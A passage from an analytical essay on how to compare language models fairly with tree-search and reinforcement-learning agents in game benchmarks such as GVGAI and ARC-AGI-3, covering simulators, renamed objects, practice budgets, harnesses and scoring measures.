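A GVGAI search agent sees the exact results of its moves in the simulator, while a language model has to predict them from the rules. Small errors in these predictions add up. If the model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all fifteen steps of the maze right 86 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 46 per cent.

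In GVGAI, a simulator gives a search agent information about the rules as well as extra computing power. Agents there have to discover the rules through simulations or repetitions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018) explains. When the avatar is next to the key, one call to `advance` shows the search agent that touching the key turns the avatar into another sprite. Canaan and colleagues treat a simulator as extra computing power, like spare boards on which a chess player can try out moves. That analogy fits GVGAI less well than chess, where both players already know the rules.

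For this reason, benchmark designers have long evaluated search and learning agents separately. The Arcade Learning Environment, a 2013 platform for Atari games, came with separate results for planning agents, which could save and restore the game state, and for learning agents. GVGAI held its first planning contest in 2014 and added a learning track in 2017. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) likens that track to the Arcade Learning Environment.

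Separate rankings don't help someone who wants to know whether a language model could replace a search agent. One remedy is to let the language model call the simulator as often as the search agent does. In the maze, it could check its whole route with fifteen calls and would see at once if a move led into a wall. The comparison would then show which agent makes better use of the simulator. But a model that can also write code could run a standard search, so the test would have to allow simulator calls and forbid programming.

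Results also depend on which search method is chosen for the comparison. In the largest level of the maze, the game can be in only 57 positions, because the avatar can stand on 16 cells before it has the key and on 41 afterwards. Trying all four moves from each position takes at most 224 calls to `advance`, fewer than half of the roughly 480 that GVGAI's sample MCTS agent makes in one turn. A simple program that remembers which positions it has tried would find the shortest route before its first move. The sample MCTS agent usually fails to reach even the key in its first round of simulations, so a poor MCTS result in a maze is weak evidence about search in general.

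### A simulator written by the language model

Another remedy is to take the true simulator away from the search agent and have it search in one built from the information that the language model gets. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, did this with ten two-player games, four of them newly invented. All the agents started with the rules in prose and records of five games. Gemini 2.5 Pro then played in two ways:

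- As a direct player, it chose each move itself.
- As a programmer, it wrote a simulator of the game in Python. The software tested the code against the recorded games and returned any errors for Gemini to fix. MCTS then chose the moves by searching in the finished simulator.

A third player used MCTS with the true simulator. Both search agents ran 1,000 simulations per move. The table shows how often the agent that searched in the written simulator won in the five games without hidden information. Each pairing played 200 matches, with each side going first in half.

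| Game | Wins against Gemini as direct player | Of these, by forfeit | Wins against search in the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 189 | 67 |

The arena didn't tell players which moves were legal, and an illegal move lost the match. All of Gemini's losses in backgammon and nearly all in generalised chess were forfeits, so we can learn almost nothing about its strategy from these two games. The search agent could list the legal moves with its own simulator. That advantage is fair in one sense, because the simulator was based on the same rules that Gemini had when it played directly. But a test of planning should tell both sides which moves are legal.

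Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence, because Gemini rarely or never forfeited but still lost almost every match. So search clearly made better use of the same information than Gemini did when it chose moves directly. The result for ordinary tic-tac-toe is less impressive than Lehrach and colleagues suggest, since they say their agent beat Gemini but 195 of the 200 matches were draws.

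The last column shows how replacing the true simulator with a written one affects results. In backgammon, the agent with the written simulator lost 185 of 200 matches, even though the simulator passed 99.93 per cent of its tests on new positions. This contradicts Lehrach and colleagues' claim that the two search agents are similarly good and that neither clearly wins any game. Both agents ran the same number of simulations, so a slow program can't explain the defeat. Rare errors may matter more than one would expect from the test score, because each decision draws on thousands of simulated games. Whatever the cause, a simulator can pass nearly all its tests and still not be a fair substitute for the real one.

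The method also depends on the rules being easy to program. In gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, Gemini used all 500 of its allowed calls, and the simulator still got about a quarter of its test cases wrong. The resulting agent forfeited 94 per cent of its matches against a search agent that used the true simulator.

Lehrach and colleagues also trained PPO agents for 10 million steps inside the written simulators. This allows a comparison of search, RL and direct play in which all three start from the same description and recordings. In Connect Four, search in the written simulator won every match against PPO. PPO beat Gemini in 92 per cent of matches when it went first but only 2 per cent when it went second. PPO had trained only against an opponent that moved at random, so a stronger training opponent might have changed the result.

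### What the names give away

A tester could replace every name in the maze with a meaningless code, in both the map and the rules. One rule would then read, "If Q7 touches Q2, it becomes Q5." The search agent and the RL agent would play exactly as before, because they identify sprites by number. The language model would still have complete rules, but it could no longer use what it has read about keys and doors. Any drop in its score would suggest how much the names had helped.

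In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used a game with platforms, ladders, enemies, a key and a door. They changed how things looked while keeping the shortest route the same, and had 120 people play each version without telling them the goal.

| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
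| Objects with misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Many people gave up on the hardest version, so the average of 20 minutes may understate how hard it was.

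Dubey and colleagues also tested an RL agent, but only on a simpler game. In that game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with recognisable pictures and about 6,500 when the pictures no longer showed what things were. The RL agent needed about 4 million with either set. Changing the pictures therefore reduced people's advantage in efficiency from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. Recognisable pictures explain only a small part of that advantage, although people could still use other knowledge, such as knowing that distinct objects are worth exploring.

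Changing the names might matter less for a language model, because its prompt states the rules, whereas Dubey's players were given none. The model might also do worse only because codes such as Q7 and Q5 are easy to confuse. Ordinary words unrelated to the game, such as "lamp" for the key, would reduce this problem. A stricter test would swap the names, so that the player has to fetch an object called "exit" and take it to one called "key". A model that followed the stated rules would win as often as it did with unrelated words.

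If the question is which agent to use, knowing about keys is a real ability and nobody should penalise a language model for it. Other agents also benefit from knowledge from outside the game. One of GVGAI's sample agents, for instance, looks one step ahead and prefers moves that bring it closer to portals and other characters, because a programmer thought this would be useful in arcade games. Changing the names is only necessary to find out whether a model can handle a game in which its usual associations don't help.

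The strategy tips in GVGAI-LLM prompts are separate from the model's own knowledge, and they may hurt its play. The sample prompt that Li and colleagues print includes a tip to collect keys, although its list of sprites contains no key. It also describes gems as enemies, while the list has diamonds and enemies as separate sprites. The sample is abridged, which may explain part of the mismatch. The tips that Jiwatode and colleagues print for their simplest maze are mostly uninformative, such as "Use walls to backtrack if needed." Running the same test without tips would show whether they help.

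### Practice before the test

Li and colleagues say they left PPO and DQN untuned to keep the comparison with zero-shot language models fair. But tuning only means adjusting the training procedure, for example by changing the learning rate. An untuned RL agent still practices by playing the game, which a zero-shot language model does not do. Without any practice, the RL agent would be a network with random weights.

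The lack of tuning may also have put RL at a disadvantage, since a learning rate that suits *Aliens* may be a poor choice for Sokoban. Li and colleagues did, however, adapt the language models' prompts to reduce spatial errors.

They leave out the number of training steps and which levels the RL agents trained on. The choice of levels can completely change a result, as GVGAI's 2018 learning contest shows. Entrants could train their agents for as long as they liked on two levels of each game, and the organisers then tested the agents on three hidden levels. Perez-Liebana and colleagues give these average scores for one of the games, covering entries and some agents that the organisers ran for comparison.

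| Agent | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| OLETS, with a simulator | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |
| Random moves | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

DQN beat OLETS on level 3, which was very similar to one of the training levels, but scored close to random play on the other two. If the RL agents in GVGAI-LLM trained on the five test levels, their average win rates of 12 and 16 per cent are poor, given that practice. If they trained on other levels, their task was much harder, and the same win rates are weaker evidence of poor play.

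The closest RL equivalent of a zero-shot language model would be a network trained on the other 112 games in the collection and tested on these six without further training. Letting the language model practise too would also make the comparison more equal.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 text games whose hidden rules are new and sometimes absurd. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work does not. An agent plays each game for five or ten episodes. Its weights never change, so it can learn only from what it remembers. The table compares agents that kept no record of earlier episodes with agents that kept complete records for as long as these fitted in the prompt. "Gain" is the average score in the last two or three episodes minus the average in the first two or three.

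| Model | Memory of earlier episodes | Best episode | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | None | 54.7 | 31.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Complete records | 63.3 | 48.0 | +16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Complete records | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |

The agents without memory, which serve as a control, improved little or not at all, so the other agents' gains came from remembering earlier episodes. The best episode is a poor measure of learning. Kimi K3's was about 23 points above its average even without memory, because it had several attempts.

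In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared these games with versions in which nothing changed between episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the situation stayed the same, but by only 2.2 when it changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. Some of the apparent learning is therefore memory of particular moves, as with DQN in the 2018 contest, and the amount differs between models.

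The study's comparison with people is less fair. Its top human score of 84.3 combines the best player's score in each game, out of 21 to 30 players, while each agent's score is an average over three trials. Taking the best of about 25 runs would raise an agent's score too. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in a different software set-up, reached 81.8. Averaging the five best players in each game gives 75.1, which is below several agents' scores.

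*Learn2Play Bench* includes no search or RL agents, so it doesn't show whether a language model learns faster than they do. But its design would suit that comparison if researchers counted every step each agent played in the real game.

### Budgets that cannot all be equal

Giving each agent the same budget doesn't solve these problems, because agents use time, computation, money and steps in the game, and making one of these equal usually makes another very unequal. The table shows this for the maze, using response times and token counts from GVGAI-LLM.

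| What is equal | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.04 seconds per move | The language model has no time to answer. |
| 36 seconds per move, the typical time for o3-mini | The search agent can simulate about 430,000 steps per move instead of 480. |
| 150 steps of practice, or ten perfect runs | PPO never updates its policy, because it collects 2,048 steps before its first update. |
| 10 million steps of practice, as for the PPO agents of Lehrach and colleagues | A reasoning model uses about 80 billion tokens. |

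More time would greatly improve the sample MCTS agent's chances in the maze. In 0.04 seconds, it has about a 2 per cent chance of finding the key from the position in the first section. In the 1.05 seconds that Gemini 2.0 Flash takes for a move, even random ten-move sequences would find it about 44 per cent of the time. In 36 seconds, they would almost certainly find it. Li and colleagues therefore compared search agents on a tight time limit with language models that had no such limit.

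Computation is hard to compare because the agents run on different hardware. Canaan and colleagues find problems with measuring it by energy, storage or the number of simulated positions, and suggest money as another possible measure. Some GVGAI studies limit the number of simulator calls instead of time, which makes search agents comparable across computers but doesn't help compare them with a language model that makes no calls.

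Money seems to offer a common measure, but the result depends on how many games an agent will play. If training costs F and each episode then costs m, the average cost per episode over n episodes is

F / n + m

As a made-up example, suppose that training an RL agent costs $50 and running it costs almost nothing, while a language model needs no training for the game but costs $0.25 per episode. The language model is cheaper below 200 episodes, and the RL agent is cheaper above that. On cost, the language model would therefore suit a researcher who wants to test a hundred new games once each, while the RL agent would suit a studio that expects a million matches of one game.

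Comparing token prices alone can also be misleading. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Kimi K3 has a higher price per token than Claude Sonnet 5 but cost less overall, using 0.56 million tokens per episode compared with 0.73 million. It also had a higher average best score (68.5 compared with 55.9).

A better approach is to run each agent at several budgets and plot its score against the budget. If one agent's curve is higher across the whole range tested, that agent is the better choice at any budget in the range. If the curves cross, the better choice changes at the crossing point. Li, Qiu and colleagues plot scores against cost, but they show only one point per agent, so readers can't see how an agent would score with more or less money. Separate curves for time, cost and practice would let readers compare agents on the budget that matters to them.

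### A protocol for the key maze

A small set of tests can separate these questions, though no single test can settle them all. SpatialGame2 is a good place to start because it takes little compute to run and only the avatar moves. Its five levels are too few, so the researchers would generate 100 new mazes, using 40 for practice and 60 for testing. They would also lower the limit from 6,000 steps to 100, so that an agent could rarely win by wandering.

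Every language-model prompt would contain the rules in prose and records of five randomly played games, but no strategy tips. The eight conditions are as follows.

| | Condition | Compare with | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language model, ordinary names | Random play | Can it play the game at all? |
| B | As A, with unrelated names such as "lamp" | A | How much do familiar names help? |
| C | As A, with "key" and "exit" exchanged | B | Does it follow the rules when the names suggest something else? |
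| D | As A, with up to 500 simulator calls per move | A | Does it fail because it predicts moves wrongly? |
| E | MCTS with 500 calls to the true simulator per move | D | Which agent makes better use of the simulator? |
| F | MCTS with 500 calls to a simulator that the language model wrote | A and E | Does search help when the information is the same, and what do errors in the written simulator cost? |
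| G | As A, after one run through each practice maze, with records of those runs | A | Does the language model learn from practice? |
| H | PPO, tested after increasing amounts of practice on the same mazes | G | How much practice does RL need to catch up? |

The researchers should also run the simple search that records the positions it has tried. With the true simulator, it would solve every maze of this size, so success in this game isn't evidence of a sophisticated search method. With the simulator written by the language model, it would fail only if the code contained a mistake. Running it would therefore help determine whether a low score in condition F came from errors in the simulator or weaknesses in MCTS.

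If the language model won 80 per cent of mazes in A, 75 in B and 40 in C, it could play without familiar names but would often follow misleading names instead of the rules. If it also won 95 per cent in D, most of its losses in A would probably come from wrongly predicting what its moves would do, since the simulator corrects those predictions but doesn't choose the route.

Token use is manageable. If every run lasted the full 100 steps, a reasoning model that used 8,000 tokens per step would need 48 million tokens to play the 60 test mazes once in condition A. Conditions D and G would use more, because simulator results and records of practice make the prompts longer.

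There is still no equal amount of practice that suits both agents. Forty runs of at most 100 steps give the language model no more than 4,000 steps, which is enough for PPO to update its policy only once. The researchers would need to test PPO at that point and again after perhaps 100,000, 1 million and 10 million steps. If PPO caught up with the language model after a million steps, it would have needed at least 250 times as much practice in the game. That figure would include the benefit of everything the language model had read before its first move, so the researchers should repeat G with the unrelated names from B.

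## Fair comparison: the software around the language model

Every language-model condition in the protocol for the key maze needs a harness, the software that turns the maze into a prompt and the reply into a move. If one team's harness shows the model only the current map, while another's also keeps the model's notes and lets it run code, the second team would probably report a higher score for the same model. If both teams published only the model's name and score, readers couldn't tell why the scores differed.

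### What a harness can do

Most of the jobs that a harness can take on have a counterpart in search or RL agents.

| Job | Example in the key maze | Counterpart in other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | List what surrounds the avatar, such as "floor above, wall to the right" | The grid of object codes that an RL network receives |
| Memory | Keep the note "the corridor below the start is a dead end" | A search program's record of positions it has tried |
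| Context handling | Decide how many past maps stay in the prompt | The number of past frames that a network sees |
| Code tools | Run a script that the model has written | No common counterpart |
| Search | Find the fifteen-move route | The tree search itself |
| Retries | Ask again after an unusable reply, or restart a lost maze | Practice episodes, or simulations that end in a loss |

Suppose the harness offers two commands, "go to the key" and "go to the exit", and finds the route itself. A program that picked between them at random would win within a few tries. A language model's win would show at most that the model knew to fetch the key first. In the largest level it wouldn't show even that, because the only route to the exit passes over the key.

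If the harness supplies an ability, the score no longer measures whether the model has it. Researchers can check for this by replacing the model with a much weaker one, or with random choices, in the same harness. If the score hardly changes, most of it comes from the harness.

It also matters who wrote the game-specific parts. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, which let it run code. In TU93, a maze game with guards, the model wrote `maze_solver.py`, then added scripts for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions. If a designer had supplied those scripts, the same win would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

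Game knowledge can also come from another model. Bedi (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. That result is little evidence of whether Gemini could have discovered the rules itself. Karten's *Continual Harness*, by contrast, describes a system in which the model stores its own memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays.

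### Hand-built parts of RL agents

RL agents also depend on their designers' software choices. Frame stacking gives the network several recent frames, which show the direction an enemy is moving. Action repeat holds each chosen action for several frames, so the agent makes fewer decisions. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent used four frames for both. These aids correspond to showing a language model past maps and letting it choose several moves per reply.

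Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training to guide the agent towards the goal. A common form uses a function Φ that rates each state, and adds

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policies are best.

In the maze, Φ could be minus the number of moves still needed to win. The player needs fifteen moves from the avatar's position on the map. Going up leaves fourteen, so with γ at 0.99 the extra reward is 0.99 × (−14) + 15, or 1.14. Going down leaves sixteen, so the extra reward is −0.84. The agent can therefore start learning which way to go from its first move, before it has found the key.

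But whoever wrote Φ had to solve the maze first. Using Φ is similar to giving a language model a harness with a built-in route finder, although the trained RL agent still has to choose its own moves in the test. The runner-up in the *Pokémon Emerald* race got similar help from rewards for reaching milestones on the route.

### lmgame-Bench with its modules on and off

*lmgame-Bench* lets researchers test harness effects directly by switching its perception and memory modules on and off. For grid games, the perception module reads the positions of objects from the game's internal data and gives them to the model as text. The memory module keeps recent states and actions, and written lessons about what to avoid.

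Each cell shows the score without the modules, then with them. The results date from May 2025, and most of the o3 scores come from a single run.

| Player | Sokoban | *2048* | *Candy Crush* |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 128.2 → 128.0 | 106.0 → 647.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 → 4.3 | 120.5 → 117.3 | 177.3 → 416.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 → 2.3 | 114.2 → 113.3 | 126.3 → 484.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 → 0.0 | 70.4 → 106.7 | 59.0 → 147.3 |
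| Random play | 0.0 | 100.4 | 116.5 |

Across all the games, 40 per cent of runs without the modules failed to beat random play, compared with about 13 per cent of runs with them. The modules also changed rankings. In *Candy Crush*, adding them moved o3 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ten models played Sokoban with and without the modules. With them, all six reasoning models scored points, while the other four stayed at zero. The modules seem to have let some models use a planning ability they already had but could not use while working from screenshots. Tests of single modules support this. In Sokoban, o4-mini scored 1.3 with neither module, 1.3 with memory alone and 5.3 with perception alone.

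In *2048*, memory raised GPT-4o's score from 70.4 to 107.0, while perception alone raised it only to 73.3. But 107.0 is only slightly above the score from random play, so memory mostly stopped GPT-4o from playing worse than chance.

The modules also rely on a second model, OpenAI's o3, which writes the lessons for every model tested. GPT-4o, for example, plays with advice from a stronger player. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Ace Attorney*, o3 also describes what is on the screen. Using the same harness for every model makes the scores easier to compare, but each score still measures the model and the harness together.

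### Two settings in ARC-AGI-3

The most public dispute over harnesses has been about ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules players must discover. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The official harness gave models no tools and very little guidance.

Even that harness changed. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent around the start of June, at a cost of more than $10,000. The same posts link to a new default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes from one action to the next, so scores from before and after that change are not strictly comparable.

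In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on hidden games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to two features of the official harness:

- After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.
- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

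A screen has 4,096 cells, and each takes at least one character, so the model could see at most the last 42 screens. By NVIDIA's count, its own very efficient agent used an average of 265 actions per public game. Even in a game that short, the model could no longer see the opening after about a sixth of the actions.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning between actions, and "compaction" summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about one-sixth as many output tokens. The model needed fewer tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

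OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. The official harness therefore made the model look far worse than the average tester, while the two settings brought its score fairly close to 48 per cent.

On the same public games, the two settings raised the score by a factor of 2.9. Comparing the public score of 38.3 per cent with the hidden-game score of 7.8 per cent would wrongly suggest a fivefold improvement.

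### The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness and with its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the context features that the model's company designed. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

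Suppose the model works out, while choosing a move, that touching a marker rotates the symbol it carries. Under the Standard harness, the model has to write this down or it may need to rediscover it later. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning that led to the discovery available for the next move, but adds no information about the game.

The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on the hidden "semi-private" games at each reasoning effort, with the cost of the full test.

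| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter performed better and cost less at every setting. In the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times as fast. Averaged over the 55 semi-private games, the best Standard result cost about $475 per game and the best adapter result about $342. Human testers cost roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

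TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. This complicates the usual explanation that the adapter succeeds because it preserves hidden reasoning. If "none" really switches off hidden reasoning, there is nothing to preserve. The gap of more than 61 points between the adapter and the Standard harness at that setting would then have to come mainly from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

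Another oddity in the Standard results is that the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in visible text, which the Standard harness can keep. ARC Prize could test this by comparing the notes from the two settings.

### Scores up to December 2026

ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. The news site Paktechstan gives the Standard scores that ARC Prize reported for three newer models, along with adapter scores for two of them. The table combines these with the earlier results on hidden games and shows each model's best reported score under each harness.

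| Month of model's listing or test | Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 (harness not labelled) |
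| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

The 97.7 score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. It is probably an adapter score, since the page's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores.

That page therefore mixes the two conditions in one column. It lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6, which appeared less than two months later. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. TNW says its own launch coverage made the mixed comparison without mentioning the harness.

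Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter. The three newest models' scores span about 31 points under the Standard harness but less than 3 with adapters, so the adapter results now barely separate them. The Standard results still separate them, but the differences may partly reflect how well each model writes notes. Gemini 4 Argon gains 48 points from its adapter and GPT-6.2 Astra gains 30, so the restricted interface doesn't handicap every model equally.

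### Harnesses built for the task

Many teams went further than the Provider Adapter by adding code tools, searchable records or planning programs. GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because several teams tested it on the same 25 public games.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3 |
| Ordinary Codex coding tool, as run by Zeng and colleagues | 62.3 |
| Rodionov's agent with a written description of the game | 96.0 |
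| The same agent with a program and exact checks | 98.8 |
| VISTA, with images and a record of every frame | 99.0 |

A model's score depends heavily on its harness, so comparing models across different harnesses can reverse their order. Rodionov's written-description agent scored 34.2 even with the older GPT-5.4 at high effort, more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the official harness. But in Rodionov's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than GPT-5.4. These scores don't measure the value of each added tool, because the set-ups differ in several ways at once.

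Schema, which has the model write and test a program that encodes the game's rules, scored 99.2 per cent with Claude Fable 5. NVIDIA's AVO is less specialised. The company first used this coding agent to speed up programs for graphics processors, then connected it to ARC-AGI-3. AVO keeps a lasting memory, and a supervising component redirects it when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions and scored 100.00.

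NVIDIA's headline claim is that AVO raised Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30 per cent comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports a test at high reasoning effort. AVO used a different effort setting and played only public games, so the 70-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the harness. NVIDIA gives a similar warning further down the same page. NVIDIA also compares AVO with VISTA, which used the same model and played the same games. AVO needed 12 per cent fewer actions than VISTA's 7,542 for the same levels, but the saving can't be credited to one component because the two systems differ in memory, observations and other details.

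Adding tools doesn't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists a March score of 50.2 per cent for an agent that searched its game logs and wrote Python scripts. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a May score of only 5.2 per cent for another harness with memory and code execution. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

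When scores are nearly perfect, comparing costs is more useful than comparing scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness but used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

### Public games and hidden games

Developers can study the public games, so a harness may suit those games in particular. In ARC Prize's launch paper, for example, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87, but the score on another game, BP35, stayed at 0. An average over both games would hide that the harness helped on only one.

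The public games are also easier, which is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on the hidden games in the official harness. A near-perfect score on the public games therefore can't replace a score on the hidden ones. But a strong system's score need not drop much on hidden games, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on them with the adapter.

The official competition tests systems on hidden games. In ARC Prize's account of its first milestone prize, one entrant warned that results on public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. That entry scored best with all of the harness's extra components switched off, so a more elaborate harness had not helped.

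By December, small-budget systems no longer needed the largest commercial models to score well on hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses hidden games despite its name. The system used an open-weight model and kept to the competition's limits on hardware and time. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* had reported only 16.53 under the same limits.

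Frieder's agents test hypotheses with short series of actions and keep confirmed rules, rejected ideas and scripts in files. The model had to be compressed to fit the hardware, and one version used weights trained with RL. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

### Minimal interfaces and hidden abilities

ARC Prize has good reasons for a minimal interface. Every company's model gets the same information and determines what information to keep, so human engineers can't supply a strategy for these particular games. ARC Prize also expects a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a person, to solve the games under these conditions.

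OpenAI objects that the official harness removes its models' earlier reasoning. The models are trained to continue from that reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex preserve it, so removing it creates a difficulty that users of those products don't face. The Decoder describes a related dispute about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available in Claude's. If so, the models couldn't use their abilities to the same extent, even though they were treated identically on paper.

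OpenAI has the stronger argument if the question is whether a model can learn these games. The adapter supplies no rules, and it lets the model keep its thoughts from one move to the next, as human players do. Its handling of memory is therefore closer to the human test than the Standard harness's is. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a harness with code tools gives the model something they lacked.

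The minimal interface is better for seeing how models cope with the same restrictions. But a shared interface can include more. The first-place approach in ARC Prize's 2026 paper track gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets it search the record with code. Researchers could give every model such a record without relying on one company's hidden reasoning format.

ARC Prize now reports both a model's score under restrictions and its score with its developer's memory features, and labels each condition on its main leaderboard. This is sensible because both scores are useful, but it only works if people keep the labels when they copy the numbers elsewhere.

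### When the rival is a search or RL agent

The case for a minimal harness is weaker when a language model is compared with a tree-search agent. An MCTS agent consists entirely of software that people designed, including how far it looks ahead, how it rates unfinished positions and how it divides its time. It has no separate "model" that researchers could test without that software. Banning similar help for the language model would therefore restrict only one of the two agents.

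The GVGAI-LLM results show how much such choices can matter, since OLETS did far better than the sample MCTS agent though both used the same simulator. Gemini 3 Flash tied with OLETS, a well-designed search program, despite having a fairly plain harness with no memory or code tools. A comparison of the best systems would need a stronger harness for Gemini too, and might turn out differently.

A fair contest should let each team use any general-purpose software, within the same limits on time or cost. Teams would have to freeze that software before seeing the test games. A language model could write new code during play, but its developers could not add a route finder after seeing a maze. The same rule would stop reinforcement-learning developers from shaping rewards around the test levels, and tree-search developers from writing evaluation functions for those levels. Restarting the real game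 would count as practice for every agent.

Researchers could isolate the language model's contribution by keeping one search program fixed and changing only the part that rates unfinished positions, which could be a hand-written formula, a network trained by RL or a language model. The key maze is too small for this test, because a simple search can try all 57 positions without rating any of them. *Boulderdash* would be more informative, because the search has to stop long before it has tried every possible future. If each version ran the same number of simulations, a difference in wins would show which rating method guided the search better. A separate comparison at equal running time would show whether the better guidance made up for any extra time it took.

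## Scores and statistics

After a fair contest, researchers still have to turn the runs into scores and decide which differences are too large to be due to chance. Either step can change which agent appears better. Li and colleagues report win rates, which are easy to interpret, and four measures that need more care: the meaningful step ratio, step efficiency, normalised reward and an overall score.

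### Meaningful steps

The meaningful step ratio is the share of an agent's steps that change the reward or the visible state of the grid. It excludes walking into a wall, choosing the nil action, and moves that cancel each other within four steps, such as going left straight after going right. A high ratio is supposed to indicate purposeful play.

Sometimes the right move is to wait. In *Wait For Breakfast*, one of the games in GVGAI-LLM, a waiter serves breakfast at a random moment. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, the player wins only by sitting on the right chair after the food arrives and eating the food. Walking to the chair early and waiting there is good play, but none of the waiting counts as meaningful. The sample prompt in GVGAI-LLM also discourages waiting, with the instruction "Avoid null actions."

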